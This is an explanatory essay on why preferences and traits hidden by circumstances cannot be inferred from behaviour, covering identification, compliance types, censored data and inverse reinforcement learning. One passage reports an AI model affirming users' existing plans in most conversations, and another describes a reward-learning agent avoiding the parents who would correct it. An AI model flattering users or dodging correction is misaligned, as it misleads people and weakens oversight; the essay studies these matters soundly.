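# Hidden human traits and the limits of inferring preferences from behaviour

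## When circumstances keep a trait from showing

People's behaviour depends partly on what they are like and partly on what their surroundings prompt or allow. Economists, psychologists and people who build AI systems often infer what someone wants from what that person does. But a person can have a trait or preference that never shows in their behaviour, because nothing around them triggers it or because something blocks the action it would lead to. Someone who differs from them only in that trait will behave in exactly the same way, so no amount of watching can tell the two apart.

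Suppose two people, Ruth and Karl, have spent their lives on an island without alcohol. Ruth would drink heavily if there were any, while Karl would take a sip and leave the rest. Neither knows this, and they are otherwise alike. A neighbour who wrote down everything they did for forty years would have two identical records. If a ship then brought rum, the records would differ within a month.

Ruth and Karl are invented, but genetics offers a similar real case. In *The Impact of Gene–Environment Interaction on Alcohol Use Disorders*, Dick and Kendler (2012) describe a variant of the gene *ALDH2* that leaves an enzyme for breaking down alcohol comparatively inactive. Carriers flush and feel unwell when they drink, and they have a lower risk of alcohol dependence. Dick and Kendler point out that genetic risk for alcohol disorders cannot show where there is no alcohol, and neither can genetic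 protection.

### Behaviour as a function of person and environment

A little notation makes the point exact. Let

b = f(t, e)

where b is behaviour, t is the person's disposition and e is the environment. A disposition means what the person would do in each possible circumstance, whether or not the circumstance ever arises; a stable disposition is a trait. The environment takes in everything outside the person that affects behaviour, including options, physical limits, information and advice. On these definitions f does very little work. The disposition is a long list of circumstances with a behaviour written against each, and f looks up the entry for e. If behaviour is partly random, the entry is a probability for each possible action, and nothing else changes.

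For the island, three environments are enough.

| Disposition | Ordinary day, no alcohol | Feast day, no alcohol | Feast day after the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's | Drinks water | Drinks water | Drinks heavily |
| Karl's | Drinks water | Drinks water | Takes a sip |

Two dispositions are observationally equivalent on a set of environments if f gives the same behaviour for both in every environment in the set. Ruth's and Karl's are observationally equivalent on the two kinds of day without alcohol, which are all the neighbour saw. The environments mask the trait if the two dispositions also lead to different behaviour in some environment outside the set, as Ruth's and Karl's do once the ship has landed. This second condition is needed because two people who would act alike in every possible environment have, by definition, the same disposition, so there would be no difference to mask.

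The neighbour's record does include varied events, such as feasts and no doubt storms and funerals. But none of them gave anyone a chance to drink, so they provide no evidence about drinking.

### Why a longer record does not help

Econometricians distinguish two limits on what can be learned from data. One is sampling error, which tends to shrink as observations are added. The other is failure of identification, a term that Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1949. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, recounts that Koopmans asked his readers to imagine knowing the probability distribution behind the data perfectly, which no finite sample allows, and then to consider what they still could not work out. More data of the same kind cannot resolve this remaining uncertainty, so Manski advises making stronger assumptions or collecting a different kind of data.

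If a bottle of rum washed ashore on the island once every ten years, forty years of notes would contain only four informative evenings. That is thin evidence about Ruth, but it is a sampling problem that a longer record would solve. With no bottles at all, forty years of notes contain no informative evenings, just like a single week of notes.

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines a quantity as identifiable when the observable facts, perfectly known, are compatible with only one value of it. Often several values remain possible, and the quantity is then partially identified if the data rule out others. Ruth's record rules out any disposition that would have led her to refuse water at a feast, but it is compatible with every possible drinking habit.

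Identifiability also depends on what one wants to know. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols*, a 2026 paper on schedules for collecting data, states that a chosen quantity is identifiable exactly when all the observationally equivalent hypotheses agree on its value, even if they disagree about everything else. For example, a cook deciding how much water to carry to the next dry feast needs only the entry on which Ruth and Karl agree.

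Someone who has to act on the entry where they disagree is much worse off, and we can say how much worse. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves a bound for any procedure that chooses an action for a person from a passively collected archive, such as a diary. The proof applies directly to the island. The day before the ship lands, the island's doctor must decide whether to ration Ruth's rum. In one possible world she has the disposition described above and the doctor should ration it, while in another she has Karl's and the doctor should leave her alone. The doctor may use any rule, including one that involves tossing coins, as long as its only information about Ruth comes from the record.

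The record has the same distribution in both worlds, so the rule recommends rationing with the same probability, p, in both. It recommends leaving her alone with probability at most 1 − p. The rule is therefore right with probability p in the world where Ruth would drink, and with probability at most 1 − p in the world where she would not. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no greater than one half, and in that world the rule errs at least half the time, however long the record is.

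Flipping a fair coin meets the bound exactly, so in the worst case the forty years of notes don't help the doctor. The bound rises with the number of possibilities. If there are ten indistinguishable worlds, each with a different right action, then by the same addition the error rate is at least nine in ten in at least one of them.

The bound concerns the worst case, but a doctor might reasonably care more about the average. If experience on other islands suggests that one person in twenty drinks like Ruth, then leaving everyone alone will be right for nineteen people in twenty and wrong for everyone like Ruth. This base rate comes from outside the record, and it improves the average result without helping the doctor tell apart people whose records are the same.

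Alpay and Alpay make clear that their result assumes there is nothing to separate the two cases, such as a reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible. Their example is a diarist who may join a church, decline, or postpone the decision. Two possible worlds contain the same messages and reported feelings but differ in a preference about commitment that the diarist has not yet expressed. More descriptions of the same friendly dinner with church members cannot show which world is real. Postponing is not a safe default, since it is also an action and may be the wrong one.

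### Missing triggers and blocked actions

An environment can hide a trait if the trait's trigger never varies or if something blocks the action the trait would produce.

Schmitt, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model*, discuss an account on which people differ in how much provocation it takes to make them aggressive. Two people with different thresholds will both stay calm if the provocation is below both thresholds and both lash out if it is above both, so the difference between them appears only when the provocation falls between their thresholds. A trigger that is always present therefore hides a trait, just as one that is always absent does. In the same way, advice that never changes can hide what people would do without it.

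Real thresholds are rarely so sharp. Schmitt and colleagues compare their own model to the Rasch model from psychological testing, in which the chance of a response depends on the gap between the person and the situation:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(d − a))

Here a is the person's aggressiveness and d is how hard it is for the situation to draw an aggressive response. Suppose one person has a = 1 and another has a = −1. When d = 0, the first responds aggressively 73% of the time and the second 27%, and a dozen observations will usually show which is which. When d = 6, the rates fall to about 0.67% and 0.09%, and telling the two people apart takes roughly a thousand observations. The trait is hard to see in this calmer situation, but it is still identifiable. It is strictly masked only when the two probabilities are equal. An observer with a short record may be unable to tell whether a trait is masked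 or just hard to see.

Ruth's case is one of blocking, because drinking was missing from her choice set, the options open to her. Physical limits can remove an option, and supervision and disapproval can do so less completely. Dick and Kendler review twin studies, which compare different types of relatives to estimate how much of the variation in a behaviour is due to genes. Genetic influence on drinking was larger among unmarried women than among women in marriage-like relationships, and larger among women without a religious upbringing. Among adolescents, genes mattered more for substance use where parents monitored less and alcohol was easy to get. Dick and Kendler interpret these results to mean that social control suppresses predispositions and opportunity allows people to act on them.

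The reading is plausible, but the statistics behind it are less secure than the summary suggests. Dick and Kendler warn that many interactions between genes and environment vanish when researchers switch to another scale, such as a logarithmic one. They also cite simulations in which logistic regression, a common method, found interactions in 70 to 100 percent of runs even though the simulated causes only added together. *Polygenic Scores Predict Alcohol Problems in an Independent Sample*, which measured predisposition directly from many genetic variants, found the same pattern with low parental knowledge and badly behaved friends, but the effects were small. The choice of scale doesn't affect the island case, because two people who both drink nothing have equal scores on any scale.

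Work can partly hide a trait. *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* reports a meta-analysis in which conscientiousness predicted job performance less well in tightly constrained occupations, such as nuclear equipment technician, than in loose ones, such as poet or lyricist. A technician who follows the procedure may be a careful person or may only be doing what the job requires. Social pressure creates a further ambiguity. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models people who go along with a common routine. Some never developed the capacity to judge for themselves, some have it but face pressure to keep quiet, and some choose to keep their judgment private. An observer who sees only the conformity cannot tell which kind of person they are looking at.

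A person's own earlier choices can also keep a trait from showing. Heavy use of a drug requires a first use, so, as *Exploring the relationship between genetic and environmental influences on initiation and progression* notes, researchers have information about progression to heavy use only for people who started. A lifelong abstainer in a city full of bars resembles Ruth before the ship, at least with regard to heavy drinking. Two twin studies that the paper cites, one on cigarettes and one on illicit drugs, found a strong relationship between the liability to start and the liability to progress. Researchers can use that relationship to infer something about abstainers, but only by assuming that it holds for them as it does for other people.

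### Two methods that start from behaviour

Economists use revealed preference to derive preferences from choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if that person chose X from options that included Y. Nobody on the island ever chose from options that included rum, so the definition does not rank rum against water for either Ruth or Karl.

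Theorists disagree about whether Ruth's and Karl's preferences differed before the ship came. Anyone who identifies preferences with actual choices must say they did not. Mentalists, who take preferences to be states of mind, reply that people have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as winning one lottery prize or another. Describing preferences as dispositions leaves open what a preference consists of, but it implies that Ruth and Karl differed all along.

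Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine learning problem, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function is a numerical description of how much a person values each state or action. In practice people also make errors, which is a separate difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists independently arrived at closely related mathematics, and that in both fields many reward functions can account for the same behaviour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that changing the reward for a state nobody can reach does not change behaviour, so collecting more demonstrations cannot reveal that reward. Some of the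 ambiguity in IRL is therefore the same as in Ruth's case, since nobody can drink rum on the island.

### When the hidden trait matters

Masking does no harm as long as future environments resemble those already observed. A cook planning another dry feast can treat Ruth and Karl as identical without error. Steinhardt makes the general point in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a model can predict well in the settings its data came from and still be wrong about an unobserved quantity, such as a buyer's preferences. The mistake becomes apparent when someone intervenes. He is concerned with models that omit something, such as a model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather. He allows that a correct model recovers the right parameters in the limit of infinite data, subject to technical conditions. Identifiability is one of those conditions, and on the island it fails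 even for a correct model.

A policy, a new product or an AI system can have the same effect as the ship. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over the years, so past data contain hardly any direct evidence of what Danes would do under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated others. It concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Because the tax had varied so little, the study had to rely on assumptions, chiefly that buyers maximise an expected reward and would go on doing so under the new tax. An AI system that learns what people want from records of their behaviour needs similar assumptions whenever it acts on what it has learned, because its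 actions may give people options they never had before.

The war in Vietnam put American soldiers in a place where heroin was cheap and about 90% pure. *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reviews the interviews that Robins and her colleagues conducted with men who came home in September 1971. In a random sample of 450, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam and about 20% had used it enough to suffer withdrawal symptoms. Officials feared that large numbers of veterans would be addicts, with some reason, since more than 90% of treated heroin addicts in earlier American studies relapsed within a year. In the 8 to 12 months after their return, however, 10% of the veterans used any heroin and just under 1% became addicted again. Heavy drinking fell from about one man in four before service to one in six in Vietnam, where the army allowed enlisted men only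 beer, and rose again afterwards.

Behaviour in either country was thus a poor guide to behaviour in the other, though this case is less clear-cut than that of the island. The men most likely to become addicted in Vietnam had often used opiates before, usually codeine cough syrup, so their earlier behaviour did differ from that of other soldiers. Most veterans said that heroin was easy to get at home, but it was more expensive and far less pure than in Vietnam, and their families disapproved. The war also brought boredom, homesickness and bad sleep, which were among the reasons the men gave for using heroin. The rates alone do not show how much of the heroin use came from dispositions the soldiers already had and how much came from the war.

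## Advice that never changes

Suppose the doctor on Ruth and Karl's island tells everyone, every day, to swim before breakfast, and 70% of the islanders do. Some of them would swim whatever the doctor said. Others swim only because the doctor tells them to, and would stay in bed if told to do that instead. Everyone is free to do either. But the doctor has never given different advice, so nobody has seen how the islanders would respond to it, and the two kinds of swimmer look the same.

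### Four ways to respond

If the doctor can recommend swimming or staying at home, and each islander can do either, there are four possible dispositions.

| Type | Doctor recommends swimming | Doctor recommends staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts | Swims | Swims |
| Never acts | Stays at home | Stays at home |
| Follower | Swims | Stays at home |
| Contrarian | Stays at home | Swims |

While the advice stays the same, an observer sees only the middle column, and so cannot tell followers from people who always act, or contrarians from people who never act.

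The types come from work on experiments in which some people do not take the treatment they are assigned. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin set out a framework for such experiments in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1996), and statisticians now sort participants into always-takers, never-takers, compliers and defiers. On the island, the doctor's advice corresponds to assigning the treatment, and swimming to taking it.

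If the doctor might also say nothing, each disposition needs a third entry for what the islander does without advice, and the four types become eight. For example, one islander might swim unless told not to, while another swims only when told to. Reversing the advice would not distinguish these two, because both swim when the doctor recommends it and stay at home when the doctor advises against it.

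### What a single rate leaves open

Let A, N, F and C be the percentages of islanders who always act, never act, follow and do the opposite. They add up to 100. When the doctor recommends swimming, the swimmers are the people who always act and the followers, so

A + F = 70 and N + C = 30.

F can be anywhere from 0, if all the swimmers would swim anyway, to 70, if they are all followers. The share of followers is therefore partially identified.

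If the doctor reversed the advice, the swimmers would be the people who always swim (A) and the contrarians (C). A can be anything from 0 to 70 and C anything from 0 to 30, independently of each other, so the total can be anything from 0 to 100. It is 0 if every present swimmer is a follower and everyone else never swims, and 100 if every present swimmer always swims and everyone else is a contrarian. Both extremes are hard to believe, but both fit the doctor's records, so the records can't narrow the prediction without a further assumption.

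Reports on whether people follow advice often include only the percentage who followed it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter, such as their health, with the AI model GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice. Someone who was advised to see a dentist and reported going would count towards the 75% whether they had already planned to go or went only because of the advice. The figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the advice changed what all, some or none of that 75% did.

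### Reversing the advice at random

Now suppose the doctor tosses a coin for each islander, recommends swimming on heads and staying at home on tails, and finds that 70% of the heads group swim and 30% of the tails group do. If the groups are large, the coin gives them nearly the same mix of types, so the same four letters describe both:

A + F = 70

A + C = 30

Subtracting one line from the other gives F − C = 40. If the island has no contrarians, 40% of the islanders are followers, 30% always swim and 30% never do.

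If there may be contrarians, the answer is a range. Contrarians swim when the doctor advises against it, and only 30% of the tails group swam, so C is at most 30. They also stay at home when the doctor recommends swimming, and 30% of the heads group did that, which happens to give the same limit. F is always 40 more than C, so it lies between 40 and 70. Each row below would produce the doctor's results.

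| Contrarians | Followers | Always swim | Never swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 15% | 55% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, nobody on the island has a fixed habit. Everyone reacts to the doctor's advice, some by doing the opposite.

Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, give the general rule. If a share p₁ of people act when the advice is for acting and a share p₀ when it is against, then

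max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ C ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁),

and F = C + p₁ − p₀. The bounds are tight when nearly everyone does as the advisor says and loose when the two rates are close together. If half of each group swam, there might be no followers at all, or the island might be half followers and half contrarians.

Econometricians often assume that there are no contrarians, which they call monotonicity. This is plausible for a reminder to get a flu vaccination but less so for a parent's advice to a teenager. Christy and Kowalski discuss an experiment in which 115 people said whether they would be organ donors. When donation was the default, 82% said they would donate, compared with 43% when they had to opt in. Given these figures, contrarians could make up between 0 and 18% of people, and followers between 39% and 57%. Although a default is not quite advice, Christy and Kowalski suggest that some people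 take it as an endorsement and go along with it, while others see it as a threat to their autonomy and go against it.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, ran an experiment similar to the doctor's coin toss. Participants read a reply for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. The researchers attributed the reply either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", and half the versions gave the recommendation without the argument. The first two columns of figures below give the share who judged that pushing was right. The last two apply the rule to those shares and ignore sampling error.

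| Source of the advice | Advice was for | Advice was against | Contrarians | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 0–27% | 43–70% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 0–23% | 54–77% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 0–18% | 57–75% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 0–19% | 59–78% |

On these figures, at least 43% of people would have given whichever verdict they had just read, even when ChatGPT was named as the source. In other research, most people judge that pushing the stranger is wrong. A researcher who had shown everyone the advice in favour would have found that a large majority supported pushing, and could easily have mistaken this for their settled moral view.

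One weakness of the analysis is that it kept only the 1,269 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Because this exclusion came after people had read the advice, it could have left the groups less alike than random assignment had made them. The judgments were also about an imaginary case. ChatGPT's replies dated from December 2022, and by the time Krügel and colleagues wrote their paper, it recognised the dilemma and no longer took a side.

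Removing the argument from the advice made no statistically detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it. But a bad justification may still matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when the justification was bad. Perhaps a bad argument puts people off more than no argument does.

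### Shares of a population and one person's type

The doctor can use the coin toss to learn about the island as a whole, but not which type any particular islander is, because each islander heard only one piece of advice. A woman who swam when the doctor recommended it may be a follower or may always swim. A man who stayed at home on the same advice may be a contrarian or may never swim. In the tails group, someone who swam may be a contrarian or may always swim, and someone who stayed at home may be a follower or may never swim.

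If there are no contrarians, anyone who swam against the doctor's advice always swims, and anyone who stayed at home when advised to swim never does. The doctor can't be certain about the other islanders but can work out probabilities. Of every 70 people who swam as recommended, 40 are followers and 30 would have swum anyway, so each has a 40/70, or about 57%, chance of being a follower. If there may be contrarians, that chance is somewhere between 57% and 100%.

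Whether the mix of hidden types matters depends on the question. Imbens and Rubin (1997), in *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variables Models*, imagine a trial in which 50% of patients improve on treatment A and 60% on treatment B. These results could arise if 10% of patients improve only on B and nobody improves only on A, or if 50% improve only on B and 40% only on A. Imbens and Rubin argue that a patient who has no idea of her own type can ignore the difference, since B gives her the better chance either way. Similarly, a doctor who only wants as many islanders as possible in the water needs only the 70% and the 30%.

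Imbens and Rubin allow that a court may need to know whether a patient who died after taking a drug would have died without it. The two rates cannot fully determine that. Working out what an islander wants is closer to the court's problem than to the patient's. Her swim is good evidence that she likes swimming if she would have swum even had the doctor advised against it, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

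Christy and Kowalski argue that a randomised experiment can contain a little evidence beyond the bounds if the question is only about the people who took part. Suppose a doctor has six patients who smoke and randomly picks three to be paid if they quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the other three. The bounds calculated from these rates allow zero, one or two contrarians, who would quit without the offer but not with it. There are 20 ways to pick three patients out of six. If two patients would always quit, two never would and two are followers, who would quit only with the offer, 8 of the 20 ways produce the observed result. With one contrarian, 6 do. With two contrarians and four followers, 12 do. The result is therefore most likely if there are two contrarians, although researchers usually assume there are none.

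Christy and Kowalski acknowledge that this evidence is weak. Their best estimate is that 18% of participants in the organ donor experiment were contrarians, but the range they consider credible runs from 0 to 30%. Under standard sampling assumptions, the method gives only bounds for the wider population, so even after a trial with a million islanders, the doctor would not know where between 40% and 70% the share of followers lies on other islands like this one.

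### Both kinds of advice for the same person

The doctor could instead toss the coin every morning for the same islander. If Ruth swims every morning the doctor recommends it and never on the others, the doctor can conclude that she is a follower without assuming anything about contrarians. If her behaviour is partly random, a long enough record gives the probability that she swims under each kind of advice.

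The doctor has to assume that Ruth's disposition stays the same from one morning to the next. He must also assume that yesterday's advice doesn't affect today's choice, and that Ruth doesn't lose patience when the advice keeps changing. Differences in the weather balance out over many mornings because a coin flip decides the advice.

People change how they respond to an advisor, which makes ordinary behaviour hard to interpret. If a friend recommends a dish and you order it, you may have already liked that kind of food, you may have learned that this friend's tips are good, or you may tend to take advice from anyone. Psychologists designed a card game to separate these reasons. In each round, the player chose between two cards, either of which might pay a dollar, and the chances of winning drifted over time. A virtual teacher, usually but not always right, also picked a card in every round,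 but the player saw its pick in only 60% of rounds, chosen at random. The hidden picks show how often players would agree with the teacher without its influence.

Players chose the same card as the teacher 48% of the time when they could not see the teacher's choice and 66% when they could. The researchers had about 750 rounds from each of 140 people, so they could estimate the effect for each person. Those who relied heavily on advice one day tended to do so the next, with a reliability of about 0.73, which gives some support for treating the response to advice as a trait.

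The model that best predicted the choices combined learning about the cards, learning about the teacher and a fixed pull towards whatever the teacher recommended. The fixed pull appeared in the first round with a new teacher, before the player had any reason to trust it. Learning about the teacher appeared later. After a win, players were more likely to keep following the teacher, or keep ignoring it, but only in rounds where they could see the teacher's pick. Because part of the response to advice was stable and part changed with experience, the assumption the doctor needs about Ruth would be only roughly true of these players.

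Outside the laboratory, an AI system that gives a recommendation every time provides no comparison between choices made with advice and choices made without it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes constant recommendation as the status quo and compares it with a system that advises on six tasks out of eight. The advice is always correct, and the system's silences are not tied to any one rule, such as staying silent when it is uncertain. If a system held back only on hard problems, the tasks without advice would also be harder, and comparing a person's choices with and without advice would confuse the effect of advice with the effect of difficulty.

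Researchers can also observe each person twice by asking for a choice before and after the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their choice. The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. The average gap between the two groups' final portfolios would have been 0 if everyone had ignored the advice and 1 if everyone had copied it. It was about 0.37.

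That gap alone could mean that 37% of people copied the recommendation or that everyone went 37% of the way. Participants' choices before the advice help distinguish these possibilities. About 81% of participants revised their portfolio, 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. Partial following was therefore common, but a scheme of four types can't represent it. Unlike the comparison between the two groups, the before-and-after comparison assumes that people revised because of the advice and not because they had second thoughts.

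The portfolio each employee saw was chosen at random, so the two groups should have started with about the same taste for risk. But their final portfolios carried different amounts of risk. Anyone who inferred risk tolerance from those portfolios would have wrongly concluded that one group was bolder. If every employee had seen the aggressive portfolio, there would have been no second group to reveal the mistake.

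### Advice that adapts to the person

An advisor's influence can stay hidden even when it gives different people different advice, if it tells each person to do what they were already going to do. People who follow the advice then behave just like people who ignore it.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Of their 572 participants, some served as advisors and the others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They decided after a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or with no advice. People rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, but the differences in average donations were not statistically significant (£25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none).

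Maier and colleagues offer the similarity of the AI and human recommendations as one explanation for the similar donations, so people may not have ignored the advice. In the chat records, the AI's suggested donations averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. The AI also affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisors. When the researchers put the donation decision to the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. They think the model accommodated the user's point of view in conversation.

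Equal averages can also hide people changing their plans in opposite directions, just as equal swimming rates can hide followers and contrarians. After the chat, four people cut their planned donation by more than £50 and one raised it by £72. For most people, though, the initial plan strongly predicted the final decision. The experiment randomised who gave the advice but let its content vary with the conversation, so it cannot show what the same people would have done if the AI had urged them all to give everything away.

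### A learner that takes its goals from its parents

In the cases so far, advice affects what people do, but it can also affect what a learner is trying to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes their answer as settling the matter. The learner in the paper's experiments is a small program that moves around a grid of twelve squares, so the results concern rules for learning and are not evidence about children.

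The father is one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money one square north is worth 10 if the right career is banking and nothing otherwise. A stethoscope one square south is worth 1 if the right career is medicine and nothing otherwise. Every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Armstrong and colleagues compare two learners. For the mother's learner, the right career is whatever the mother would say. For the either-parent learner, it is whatever the first parent it asks says.

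Suppose first that the parents always agree and are equally likely to favour banking or medicine. The father's advice is then as good as the mother's, and he is nearer. Both learners therefore go to him, come back and collect the right object, which takes three moves. They earn 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 half the time and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 the other half, for an average of 5.2. An observer could not tell the two learners apart, even after watching them in a thousand such families.

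Now let the parents answer independently, so that they disagree half the time. The mother's learner makes the longer trip to the mother. That takes five moves in all and earns 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0. The either-parent learner still goes to the father and by its own reckoning still earns 5.2. Armstrong and colleagues take the mother's answer as the correct one, however, and score both learners by it. In a quarter of families both parents say banker, and the either-parent learner earns 9.7. In another quarter both say doctor, and it earns 0.7. In the remaining half it picks up the wrong object and earns −0.3, the cost of the moves. Its true average is

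¼ × 9.7 + ¼ × 0.7 − ½ × 0.3 = 2.45,

less than half of what the mother's learner gets. The score depends on treating the mother as right, but the difference in behaviour does not, since one learner walks east and the other walks west.

The parents' agreement hides this difference only while the learners are unsure what the parents will say. In another experiment, both parents always say doctor, and both learners have time to adapt to this during training. The mother's learner goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9. The either-parent learner avoids both parents and takes the money. Until it asks a parent, it counts each career as half right, so it values the money at half of 10, which is more than it could earn as a doctor. It values this plan at 4.9, but the plan's true reward is −0.1.

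## Actions the person cannot take

The islanders could swim or stay at home, whatever the doctor advised. But Ruth could not drink before the ship came, even if she wanted to. What an observer can learn about someone in her position depends heavily on whether the observer knows that an option is missing.

### A limit the observer knows

Suppose a hire company fits its cars with a device that stops them going faster than 90 km/h. On an empty motorway, one customer would choose to drive at 100 and another at 140. In the company's cars, both drive at 90. Let t be the speed a driver would choose without the device, which is one entry in the driver's disposition, and let c be the fastest the car will go. The speed an observer records is

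b = min(t, c),

the smaller of the two. Statisticians call such records censored. If a customer drives at 75, the observer knows that t is 75. If a customer drives at 90, the observer knows only that t is 90 or more.

Imagine that 31% of customers drive slower than 90, at an average of 77, and the other 69% drive at 90. These records answer some questions completely, such as what share of customers would choose to drive slower than 80. For the average preferred speed, they give only a lower bound. Even if nobody at the limit wanted to go any faster, the average would be

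0.31 × 77 + 0.69 × 90 = 86.

The observer can put an upper bound on the average only by assuming a maximum speed. If nobody would drive faster than 160, the average is at most 0.31 × 77 + 0.69 × 160 = 134. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) surveys work in which researchers first establish what the data imply with almost no assumptions, then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows the range.

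The Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, gives a single figure instead by assuming that preferred speeds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose centre may depend on known facts about each driver, such as age. In any normal distribution, 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average, and 31% lie more than half a standard deviation below it. So if 16% of customers drive slower than 80 and 31% drive slower than 90, the average preferred speed must be 100 and the standard deviation 20. The curve then implies that, without the device, 16% of customers would drive faster than 120 and about 2% faster than 140.

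The observer can test the lower part of the curve. About 7% of customers should drive slower than 70, and if 20% do, the assumption is wrong. The observer can't test the assumption above 90, because the company's records would be the same whether the 69% all wanted to drive at 95 or half of them wanted to drive at 140. The Tobit model extrapolates from slow drivers to fast ones, which is reasonable if they differ only in degree and misleading if some customers hire cars to race. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

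Even if the curve is right, it implies only that about 23% of the drivers at the limit would go faster than 120. It doesn't identify which ones, so it can't distinguish a customer who would drive at 100 from one who would drive at 140.

### A limit the observer misses

An observer who did not know about the device would conclude that most of the company's customers like to drive at exactly 90. Steinhardt and Evans warn that inverse reinforcement learning can make this kind of mistake. If a system wrongly assumes that a person can take some action, it may infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it. The same can happen when the person lacks information. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew the closing time will infer that they like walking and miss that they wanted a drink.

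Checking predictions would not expose the mistake about the cars. While the device stays in place, the belief that these people like driving at 90 predicts their next journey as well as the true explanation does.

An observer can draw a strong but wrong conclusion about what someone prefers. For example, a man takes the stairs to his office ten days in a row, and an observer wants to know whether he prefers the stairs or the lift. Before the first day, the observer considers the two preferences equally likely.

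Many systems that learn from behaviour assume that people choose noisily, usually but not always taking what they like best. In the rule that Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) use in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, the probability that a person picks option x is

P(x) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(y)),

where r is the reward of an option, β measures how reliably the person picks the better one, and the sum runs over every option y in the choice set. If the man's preferred route is worth 1 more to him than the other and β is 1, he takes it with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%.

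If the lift works, a man who prefers the stairs takes them 73% of the time and a man who prefers the lift takes them 27% of the time. Each day on the stairs therefore multiplies the odds that he prefers them by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. After ten such days the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

If the observer knows that the lift is broken, the choice set contains only the stairs. Both kinds of man are certain to take them, so each day's observation multiplies the odds by 1, and the odds are still even after ten days.

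Now suppose the observer doesn't know, but allows a 10% chance that the lift was broken throughout. The probability of seeing ten days on the stairs is

0.9 × 0.73¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.139 if he prefers the stairs, and

0.9 × 0.27¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.100 if he prefers the lift.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives odds of about 1.4 to 1. A modest doubt about the lift has removed nearly all the evidence. Even a doubt of one in a thousand would reduce the odds to about 44 to 1, from 22,000 to 1.

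| Days on the stairs | Odds he prefers them, if the lift certainly works | Odds with a 10% chance that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |

The odds in the last column peak on the third day and then fall. A noisy chooser with a working lift would probably use it at least once over many days, whichever route he preferred, so a long run on the stairs suggests that the lift is broken. By the tenth day, the probability that it is broken has risen from 10% to 84%.

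If the man then takes the lift on the eleventh day, the odds that he prefers the stairs jump to about 8,100 to 1. His ride shows that the lift was not broken throughout, so the ten days on the stairs count as choices after all. (This assumes that the lift was either broken the whole time or working the whole time. If someone might have repaired it on the tenth evening, the ride shows much less.)

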